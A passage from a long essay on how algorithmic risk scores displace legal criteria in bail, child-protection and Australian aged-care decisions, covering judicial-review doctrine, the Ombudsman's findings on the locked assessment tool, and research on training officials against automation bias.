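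They also kept the number of releases the same. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, they compared that judge's results with the expected results of releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. Otherwise a lenient judge would look like a poor forecaster simply for releasing more people.

On this comparison, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than someone picking at random. These shares describe the judges as a group, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which of them made good overrides.

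The more accurate and less accurate judges used the information in the score in much the same way and differed mainly in how they used other information. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release. That arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant, so reacting to it adds noise to the judges' decisions.

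This is a serious objection to relying on officials' judgement, but the 90 per cent figure may not apply to other settings. The bail judges had little context to work with. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Child-protection teams in Douglas County spend an average of 12 minutes on a referral, and they have a new allegation to consider, which the tool does not receive.

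A randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a different result (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, September 2025). The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Seeing it made the judge agree with the tool about 6 percentage points more often, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following the tool would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

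Both studies can be right, because a tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any difference in strictness. In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's own decisions.

### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Accuracy was a fair measure of the mid-Atlantic judges' decisions because the law allowed them to consider a fact about a defendant only if it bore on the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A judge who released someone to spare a family hardship, without regard to that risk, would have departed from the legal test. The score covered almost everything the judges had to assess, so poor forecasts meant they were applying the test badly.

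Even there, the figures do not show whether judges misjudged the risk or applied another test. Angelova and colleagues therefore looked for signs that other aims explained their results. For example, they repeated the analysis for defendants of different races and ages and for more and less serious charges, and found much the same pattern each time. This suggests that most of the problem was poor forecasting. They also warn that their approach is hard to extend to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once and a tool usually covers only some of them.

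Child protection raises the same difficulty. Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 reports with the top score, and 35 of the children in each group later enter foster care. The first supervisor dismisses 20 reports because what the callers allege would not be neglect even if it were true. Seven of those 20 children later enter foster care, which is the expected number if the supervisor had dismissed 20 reports at random. The second supervisor dismisses 20 reports because the families live in an expensive suburb, and only three of those children later enter foster care.

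The second supervisor clearly predicted removal better, but did so by deciding by address instead of applying the law, as the first had. The seven removals don't show that the first supervisor was wrong about the reports, since the evidence that led to the removals may have appeared months later.

The first supervisor could not use this defence if they had dismissed the same 20 reports because they thought these children were less likely than others to end up in care. The seven removals would then count against the supervisor's claim, because the forecasts would have been no better than chance. Reviewers can test a forecast against later outcomes, but to test a claim that an allegation falls short of neglect, they have to compare the report with the legal definition.

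## When following the score breaks the law

An official who lets a score replace the legal test may be acting unlawfully, and the person affected can ask a court to set the decision aside. In this process, known as judicial review, judges check whether the official had the power to decide and used it properly, but they don't usually make the decision themselves. Courts developed most of the rules they apply before the software existed, to deal with officials who had deferred to a policy, a superior or another department.

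### Legal limits on deferring to a score

Officials fetter their discretion when they apply a fixed rule, or someone else's view, where the law requires them to judge the case themselves. The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). A government department had the power to pay grants towards new industrial equipment and had decided not to pay them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it got no grant for them. The company lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Reid said that a department with many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as officials would still listen to anyone with something new to say.

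Under this test, an agency could lawfully have a policy of investigating every family that scores 18 or more, provided its staff would consider reasons to exempt a particular family. A written power to override the score doesn't prove that they would. If managers discourage overrides until nobody attempts one, a judge may conclude that the policy has become a fixed rule in practice.

Officials must also consider everything the law requires them to consider, and nothing it excludes. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister approved a grant of land on the basis of a report that understated what a mining company stood to lose. The company had since written to correct the report, but the minister's briefing omitted the correction. The High Court held that the minister had to consider the most recent information the department had. An official who relies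 on a score calculated from last month's records, without reading what has arrived since, risks the same mistake.

But *Peko-Wallsend* also shows why judicial review will miss much criteria displacement. Judges generally let the official decide how much weight to give each consideration, and intervene only if the result is plainly unreasonable. In the invented detention case, an official who gave hardship a weight of zero would have ignored something the law required the official to consider, and a court could set the detention aside. If the weight had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the detention would probably stand, even though nobody had chosen the new weight.

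An agency can break the law by relying on a score without checking its accuracy. Canada's prison service used psychological risk tools on Indigenous prisoners for years, despite knowing of concerns that the tools might not work for them. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that, by failing to check the tools, the service had breached a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate.

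Unauthorised delegation means letting someone else make a decision that the law gave to you. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a British housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected, and he refused a company's application on that basis. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision. A screener who always adopts the result of a vendor's model is in much the same position as the housing minister.

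Legislators can authorise a computer to make decisions, and several Australian Acts treat a program's output as the official's own decision. Without such a provision, the output may have no legal effect. In 2018, Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated tax letter, which appeared to cancel some interest charges, was not a decision because no official had reached that conclusion.

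People can rarely prove any of these faults unless they know the official's reasons. British and Australian judges don't recognise a general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an official who stops someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. A score alone would be a poor way to meet that requirement, since the recipient couldn't tell which fact to dispute.

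### Scores as unpublished rules

American law offers a further argument, about how an agency adopted a score. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. It can issue guidance without taking these steps, but only if the guidance leaves officials free to decide otherwise. An agency that treats a score as binding has arguably made a rule without following the required procedure.

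Courts have applied this reasoning to a number before. The US Food and Drug Administration set an "action level" in corn of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. The agency described the level as a guide to its own enforcement. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court found that the agency had treated the level as binding in practice, and so should have asked for comments before setting it. In 2018 an Arkansas judge struck down the state's home-care formula under state law because officials had adopted it without proper public notice.

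The argument is strongest against a locked score, a default that staff almost never override, or software that removes an option, such as the immigration tool that could no longer recommend release. It is weak where officials often disagree with the score, because the agency can then plausibly call the score guidance. The federal Act also exempts benefits and grants, although other statutes and agencies' own regulations often restore the duty to consult. A successful challenge may change little, since the agency can publish the same formula, read the objections and adopt it anyway, but the public would at least have had a chance to see it and object.

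### Sentencing scores and credit scores

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to limit how judges use risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to prison. The Supreme Court held that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges may use it as one factor in that decision, or when setting the conditions of probation, but they must explain what else supports the sentence.

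The court also required a written warning with each score. The warning must state, among other things, that the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk, and that the developers did not design the tool for sentencing. This helps judges understand what the score measures. But enforcement depends largely on judges' own accounts of how they used the score, which may be unreliable.

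The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

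The restriction covers public bodies as well as companies, so a European agency may not be able to avoid it by having an official approve each result. National law can still authorise automated decisions, but only with safeguards, which the court says must include at least the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result.

Courts have not yet settled how much someone must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement with the score would not be enough to prove that someone did so.

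A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might help, and would also help someone whose home care had been cut.

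### Australia's locked home-care scores

Australia has removed from its aged care assessments the human intervention that European law requires. According to *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, specialists who assessed older people for home care packages before November 2025 used clinical judgement to decide what to approve. Since 1 November 2025, when the Support at Home programme began, the assessor has entered answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. The assessor can't change either result, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate.

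The funding algorithm follows programmed rules, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. Ideally, the developers would also have followed people over time to learn whether their support was enough, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can cost someone between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

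The government deliberately removed the override to make results consistent, against expert advice. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email in which officials circulated agreed points about the override 18 days before the programme began. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

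#### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public could not find out how an assessor's answers produced a result. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and the other on having a body to monitor and audit them.

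Anderson doubted that the department understood the law it was administering. According to the report, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* also reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. This complicates the case for an override, which would give more power to assessors who may lack those qualifications. But it also weakens the department's position, because the formula depends on the same assessors' inputs.

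Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that such a case shows how a disputed result can affect someone, but not how well the system works overall.

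#### Review outcomes

By March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review of their result, SBS News reports, compared with 178 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of these reviews. A breakdown from Aged Care Guide accounts for 541:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
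| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

The success rate depends on which reviews one counts. Reviewers changed 22 per cent of the 606 decisions, but 59 per cent of the 224 that they affirmed or changed. The second figure better reflects what happened when a reviewer ruled on a decision. Neither figure measures how many results are wrong across the programme, since people with a surprising result are more likely to complain. Some of those who withdrew may have given up on a good case, and others may have solved the problem another way.

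A successful review also doesn't show that the formula was at fault, because the assessor may have entered a wrong answer. Reviewers who have to use the same formula can correct that kind of mistake, but they can't correct a formula that gives too little weight to a real need.

#### The government's defence and response

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it more consistently and fairly. Assessors also still use professional judgement. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*, they use their expertise to collect evidence through questions and observation. Social Mag notes that they also help to prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits the software sets.

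An experienced assessor may notice that someone who claims to cook every day has an empty fridge, but recording this has no effect if the formula gives it no points. Assessors can still use their judgement to answer the formula's questions more accurately, but they can no longer decide how much each answer counts, as they could under the old system.

The department also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to revise the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing whether assessors understand a question is useful, but it can't show whether the current formula assigns the right amount of care.

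The government has since made several changes that leave the lock in place. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that a rapid review announced in June 2026 excluded human oversight. From 29 June, assessors could reopen an assessment to correct a clear input error. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts called this a workaround, since assessors could amend their answers but still not overrule the result. Assessors may also be tempted to change a true answer to get a fairer result, as caseworkers in Wisconsin did with their scores.

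On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. Anderson had recommended legislation to let assessment officials substitute their own decision, but the department only "noted" this recommendation.

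A Senate committee made much the same recommendation in November, that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* adds that the committee wants the law to allow this at the point of assessment and has extended its inquiry by a year. The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, but Aged Care Insite reports that the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate on it.

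### When legislation makes the formula decisive

The law gives assessors no discretion over funding or priority, so an assessor who accepts the tool's result is not fettering a discretion. Substituting another funding level would be unlawful. If Parliament chose this arrangement, the score has apparently displaced no standard.

That answer is right that the computer's result is final but incomplete about the formula. Parliament passed the Aged Care Act 2024, the government wrote detailed rules under it, and the department built the software. A law that makes a computer's result final settles who decides, but not necessarily what should count. Suppose an Act promised funding according to need, and the program gave no points for supervision at night. People with dementia who wander after dark would get too little, although no legislator had voted to exclude them.

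The US Supreme Court faced a similar mismatch in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990). Under the statute, a child qualified for disability benefits if their condition was comparable in severity to one that would disable an adult. The Social Security Administration's regulations allowed benefits only for children whose condition matched, or was medically equal to, one on an official list. Adults who did not qualify through the list got an individual assessment, but children did not. The court struck the regulations down because they were narrower than the statute. In 1996 Congress openly changed the standard itself. It replaced the comparison to adults with a stricter test and ended the individual assessments that had followed the ruling, and many children lost eligibility.

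The agency's list displaced the standard in the first stage, and Congress replaced the standard in the second. The Australian tool's position between these two depends on how closely its formula follows the Act and the rules, which outsiders can't establish until they can reproduce its results. Anderson's doubts about whether the department understood its own legal framework make it harder to assume that somebody knowingly chose every weight. If the formula departs from the legislation, the developers displaced the standard before any assessor used the tool, and the assessors had no power to correct it.

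### A discretion the software never received

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires people on unemployment benefits to do things such as attend appointments, and penalises those who don't. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment after a failure, but nobody added a step for this to the computer system. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes how the system went on cancelling payments automatically once a relevant failure had been recorded. The system cancelled the payments of 964 people this way.

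Suppose someone misses an appointment without a reasonable excuse, but losing the payment would leave them homeless. After the change, an official could have decided that cancelling it was too harsh. In practice, officials decided only whether the person had an excuse. The Ombudsman found that the system had restricted officials' use of their discretion and led them not to make the decision at all.

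A failure of communication caused the error. The policy behind the amendment was based on the assumption that systems and processes would not need reworking, and people wrongly assumed that the law's drafters knew how the software worked. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The employment department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. It later accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*.

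This case falls just outside the definition of criteria displacement because no official saw a score, but the legal fault is much clearer than in aged care. The software applied a different test from the one Parliament had chosen. An agency could catch this kind of error by listing every point at which a statute gives an official a choice and checking that the software stops at each one for an official to decide.

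### Officials who would not check the computer

Staff can also have the power to correct a result and fail to use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs had refused him a protection visa. He appealed, and one division of the appeals tribunal sent the case back for the department to reconsider. A second division, which was dealing with his family, found that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first had already decided his appeal.

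Staff recorded only that the second division had no jurisdiction. In October 2023 the computer system treated this entry as meaning that he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled the bridging visa he held while he waited.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected his application on the false ground that his protection claim was no longer pending. They rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although the department had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful. When Mr D complained, the department replied that a decision could not be reviewed once made. His third application succeeded, but by then the family had been without an income for more than two months.

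This resembles automation bias more than criteria displacement, because the legal test stayed the same but staff accepted a false record about whether Mr D met it. Restoring an override would help an aged-care assessor who can see that a result is wrong. It would have done little for Mr D, because staff could already have revoked the cancellation but didn't look at the evidence. The department agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including reviews of why the correction took so long and whether its safeguards for automated decisions were sufficient.

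### Consistency and the power to make exceptions

The law also protects people from officials who depart from a policy without good reason. In *Lumba v Home Secretary* (2011), the Home Office had kept foreign prisoners in detention after their sentences ended. Its published policy favoured release, but officials were secretly applying a policy of detaining almost everyone. The UK Supreme Court held this unlawful. People are entitled to have officials consider their case under the published policy, and they can't argue for an exception to a policy they don't know exists.

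American courts have even accepted formulas that settle part of a case. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a table that disability officials used to decide whether suitable jobs existed for a claimant, based on the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. Asking an expert in every case would have been slow and could have produced different answers for similar people. The agency had adopted the table through public rulemaking, and claimants could still present evidence about their own abilities and argue that the table did not fit their case.

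This supports a serious case for Australia's lock. More than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of support on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics. If the budget is fixed, an assessor who moves one client up a level may leave less for people in the queue. Studies of American judges have found that overrides can also be biased or mistaken. Overrides might also give more to people who argue well, or whose children do, than to those who accept the first answer.

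These are good reasons to limit and check overrides, but they don't justify making every result final. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, told SBS News that standardised assessment was welcome but that the algorithm would inevitably make some errors, which assessors should be able to correct. *British Oxygen* allows a similar arrangement, in which officials apply a firm policy but will consider exceptions.

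Anderson proposed allowing an exception to the formula's result where it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Under the first ground, a reviewer can check, for example, whether the funding would pay for the help with eating that a person's condition requires. The second ground is much looser, because more funding is in almost everyone's interests, and assessors who applied it generously could undo the consistency that the formula was meant to provide.

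## Training staff to keep applying the standard

The power to depart from a score is useful only if officials know when to use it. If Australia gave its aged care assessors back their override, they would need training to recognise clinically inappropriate results. Most research on training people to work with automated advice focuses on the narrower task of noticing when the advice is factually wrong. Such training can reduce automation bias, but some versions would also teach officials to apply the score's criteria instead of the law's.

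### Why "appropriate reliance" is the wrong lesson

Researchers often describe the goal of training as appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An instructor needs an answer key to mark trainees' decisions, and the obvious key for a predictive tool is the target variable, because the agency already has it on record. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, point out that this works only if the recorded outcome matches both what the system predicts and what the person is trying to achieve, which is often not the case in social work, criminal justice and health care.

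An instructor who marks trainees against later court removals may end up advising a trainee who applies the law correctly to rely more on a tool that forecasts removals. Suppose the instructor uses 100 old hotline reports, 50 of which met the legal definition of neglect. Courts later removed the child in 20 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. A trainee who applies the definition perfectly investigates the 50 reports that met it and dismisses the rest. Marked against removals, this trainee gets 60 right, because courts removed 20 of the children the trainee investigated and did not remove 40 of those the trainee dismissed. A trainee who simply follows the tool, which forecasts removal correctly in 80 of the 100 cases, gets 80 right.

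*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the measures of how well Allegheny County's staff work with their screening tool. These measures judge staff against the outcome the tool predicts, on the assumption that workers should learn to act as the system would. Training staff to do well on these measures would reinforce any shift in criteria that seeing the score had already caused.

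Marking trainees against outcomes works when the criterion is a forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss court, but the instructor should then mark only the forecast and not the decision to detain.

### Practising critical use

Kawakami and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call critical use, where officials weigh a score's prediction against knowledge the system lacks. Instructors assess this by looking at how trainees reach their decisions, so they don't need recorded outcomes to judge those decisions.

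The researchers tested the idea in a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Novices trained mainly by making AI-assisted screening decisions in quick succession, with no real family at stake. With this practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. From the novices' explanations of their decisions, the researchers found that they had used the written account of each case, which the model never received, to learn when to rely on its prediction.

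This is the most relevant evidence that people can learn to use information that a score leaves out. Its weakness is that it uses experienced workers as the benchmark, and their decisions are not always a good model. Some experienced staff in Allegheny followed the score against their own judgement because managers were tracking overrides, and others elsewhere have relied on hunches about how a parent ought to behave. A trainee can also read the caller's account closely and still misapply the law, for instance by treating an untidy house as neglect. A panel that applied the legal definition to the practice cases without seeing the scores would be a better benchmark. An online experiment also cannot show whether novices would keep looking beyond the score in an office with a backlog and a monthly meeting about overrides.

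In a 2022 paper, Kawakami and colleagues sketched two exercises for Allegheny's workers. In one, workers decide real historical cases with the tool's help and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score before seeing it and learn how close they were. The guessing exercise would have helped the Douglas County worker who wrongly thought the tool counted criminal records, because a few bad guesses would have exposed the mistake. But someone who becomes very good at guessing scores has also practised judging cases the way the tool scores them. An instructor could address this by marking trainees on how they explain each gap between guess and score, and ignoring the size of the gap.

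The same paper recommends backward design, a method from teaching research. Designers first decide what learners should be able to do, then how to measure it, and then write the lessons. Defining the goal first may reveal that the problem isn't a lack of training. The researchers did not plan to build a full course for Allegheny's tool, because they expected their work with the screeners to show a need for fundamentally different tools.

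### Training against automation bias

Much of the older research concerns pilots and plant operators. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and half the students also saw it miss two faults out of ten during training.

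During the test that followed, the aid missed another fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. The two groups did about equally well by the second miss, so the first group seems to have learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning.

Students who had experienced misses in training were no better than the rest at rejecting a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one, 74 per cent of all the students followed it, and a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the alarm was silent.

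The analysis covered only 23 students, so the percentages are rough. But if people learn to catch only the failures they have practised, agencies have to choose practice cases carefully. A screener who has practised finding a stranger's convictions in a family's record may get better at finding faulty records, but that gives no reason to expect them to notice when a correct score leaves out the allegation. The course would need separate practice on scores that predict removal accurately but have little bearing on the report.

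Reviewers have disagreed about how much training can reduce automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. *Check the box!* (2023) describes a flight-simulation study in which participants did better than a control group after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Both can be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. In the same flight study, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so an agency shouldn't assume that having teams make decisions will solve the problem.

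*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best recent test of trained professionals, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

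Physicians whose chatbot advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had none. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Yet NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the chatbot was optional, and that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to use it.

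The trial shows that professionals can still make serious mistakes after 20 hours of general training. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every participant to take it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Alongside the advice, half of them saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. A similar warning light might have caught some of Allegheny's miscalculated scores, but it wouldn't help against displacement. Three models trained to predict removal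 would all give Daniel, the boy in the dirty shirt, a high score, so the light would be green even though a dirty shirt isn't neglect.

Nobody appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that trained public officials to use a score and then measured which criteria they applied. The nearest studies compare groups of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. The academy's education may be the reason, but the academy also selects its students, who could have differed from the public before they arrived. According to the paper, reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice. A course that makes staff less deferential to scores could therefore leave them just as ready to dismiss a useful one.

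Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated their experiment on stereotyped advice with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who did not show the selective adherence that citizens had shown. They ran the repeat shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of the danger. If so, a well-known local failure may be good teaching material. But it would teach staff about the kind of failure it involved, here ethnic discrimination, and might not help them notice when a factor they should consider has come to count for less.

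### A course built around the standard

A course on a particular score should start with the legal test. Staff would practise on old files without scores until they could apply the test and explain their disagreements about it. They would then learn the same six things about the tool that the Douglas County table covers, from what the tool predicts to which parts of the legal test it leaves out.

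A briefing alone isn't enough to teach staff what a score means and which inputs it uses. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that after child-welfare screeners used a predictive model in a simulated review, one said the team had not known enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. In Douglas County, some workers misunderstood the tool's inputs even after three hours of training. An instructor should therefore test staff on both subjects, and again whenever the developers change the model.

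Staff would spend most of the remaining time on practice cases. In some, the score would be out of date or wrong because of a faulty record. In others, it would be correct but irrelevant, or would reveal a danger the official had missed. If every practice score were misleading, staff would learn only to distrust the tool.

This invented exercise is for a county whose tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, without using the new report. A neighbour calls on a Sunday. The night before, they heard six-year-old Leo crying from about seven o'clock. He told them through the door that he was alone, and no adult came home until after midnight.

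| Step | What a good trainee writes |
|---|---|
| 1. State the standard | Investigate if the alleged facts, if true, mean that the child lacked the supervision his age requires and faced a real risk of harm. |
| 2. Record a view on each criterion | Supervision: five hours alone at night is far too long at six. Risk of harm: real, because he couldn't have coped with a fire or an injury. Provisional decision: investigate. |
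| 3. Open the score | 3 out of 20. |
| 4. Say which criterion it bears on | It may bear slightly on risk of harm, since few records means no known pattern. It has no bearing on whether he had supervision on Saturday. |
| 5. Decide and give reasons | Investigate. The allegation meets both parts of the test. |

The instructor then gives other trainees the same call with a score of 18. They should reach the same decision for the same main reasons. A trainee who writes "high-risk family" and says nothing about Saturday night has replaced the test with the score, even though the decision to investigate is correct.

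In a third version, Leo is eleven, the neighbour reports that he spent an hour alone after school, and the score is again 18. The trainee at first decides not to investigate. As in Daniel's case, the high score is a good reason to open the family's file. If the file contains two confirmed reports that Leo's parents left him alone overnight, the trainee may judge the risk to be more serious, and should cite those reports. If the file contains nothing about supervision, the first decision should stand.

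Trainees record a view before they open the score because the order seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement became more likely to defer to it. But people also tend to defend a view they have just written down. Partly for that reason, the fourth step makes trainees consider what the score could add before they dismiss it.

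Experienced screeners and a lawyer would give feedback after reading the same reports without the scores. Where they disagreed, the instructor should accept either decision and grade the reasons given. Writing out all five steps for every call would be impractical in an office that makes more than 80 decisions a day. Staff could do it in training and for a small sample of live cases. For the rest, they could note only a provisional decision before opening the score.

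### What Allegheny's screeners wanted on the screen

Training will have less effect if the screen shows only the score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible changes to Allegheny's tool with 12 call screeners and supervisors. Staff most liked the changes that would help them understand the score, give them more control or let them send feedback. They wanted to bring in what they knew about a case, which they can't do with the usual explanations of how a model works.

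They were less comfortable with some standard statistical aids. One proposed aid would have shown what happened to the families whose records were most similar to those of the newly reported family. Another would have warned staff that a case was unusual when the database contained few like it. In discussing these ideas, they expressed unease about judging a family by similar past cases at all. The law partly supports this unease, because what happened to other families is not evidence of whether this child's parents left him alone on Saturday.

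Of the ten ideas, the most promising for preventing displacement concerned the difference between the type of risk workers assess and the type the AI predicts. A screen that displayed both would remind a supervisor that a score of 18 is a prediction about the next two years, while the report is about last weekend. But the researchers used this idea to start a discussion and did not ask staff to rate it. The interviews could not show how a redesigned screen would change decisions.

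Explaining a score to staff can make them rely on it too much. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explaining a prediction at the moment of decision led people to rely on it more, even when it contained large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. Simple prompts to stop and reflect have sometimes worked better. An agency could try showing the score with a short list of the criteria it doesn't cover, and a space for the official's view on each.

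If only overrides require paperwork, the effect of training staff to disagree with the score will be hard to sustain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

### Auditing decisions with and without the score

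To tell whether training has worked, an agency needs to know whether each legal criterion still affects decisions as much when officials see the score as when they don't. Completion certificates and agreement rates can't show this.

For bail, auditors could write pairs of fictional files that differ only in the hardship detention would cause. In one file the defendant lives alone, and in the other they are the only carer for a young child. Each judge would see one file from each pair, with the score shown or hidden at random. Suppose the judges detained these shares of defendants:

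| | Low hardship | High hardship | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Score shown | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

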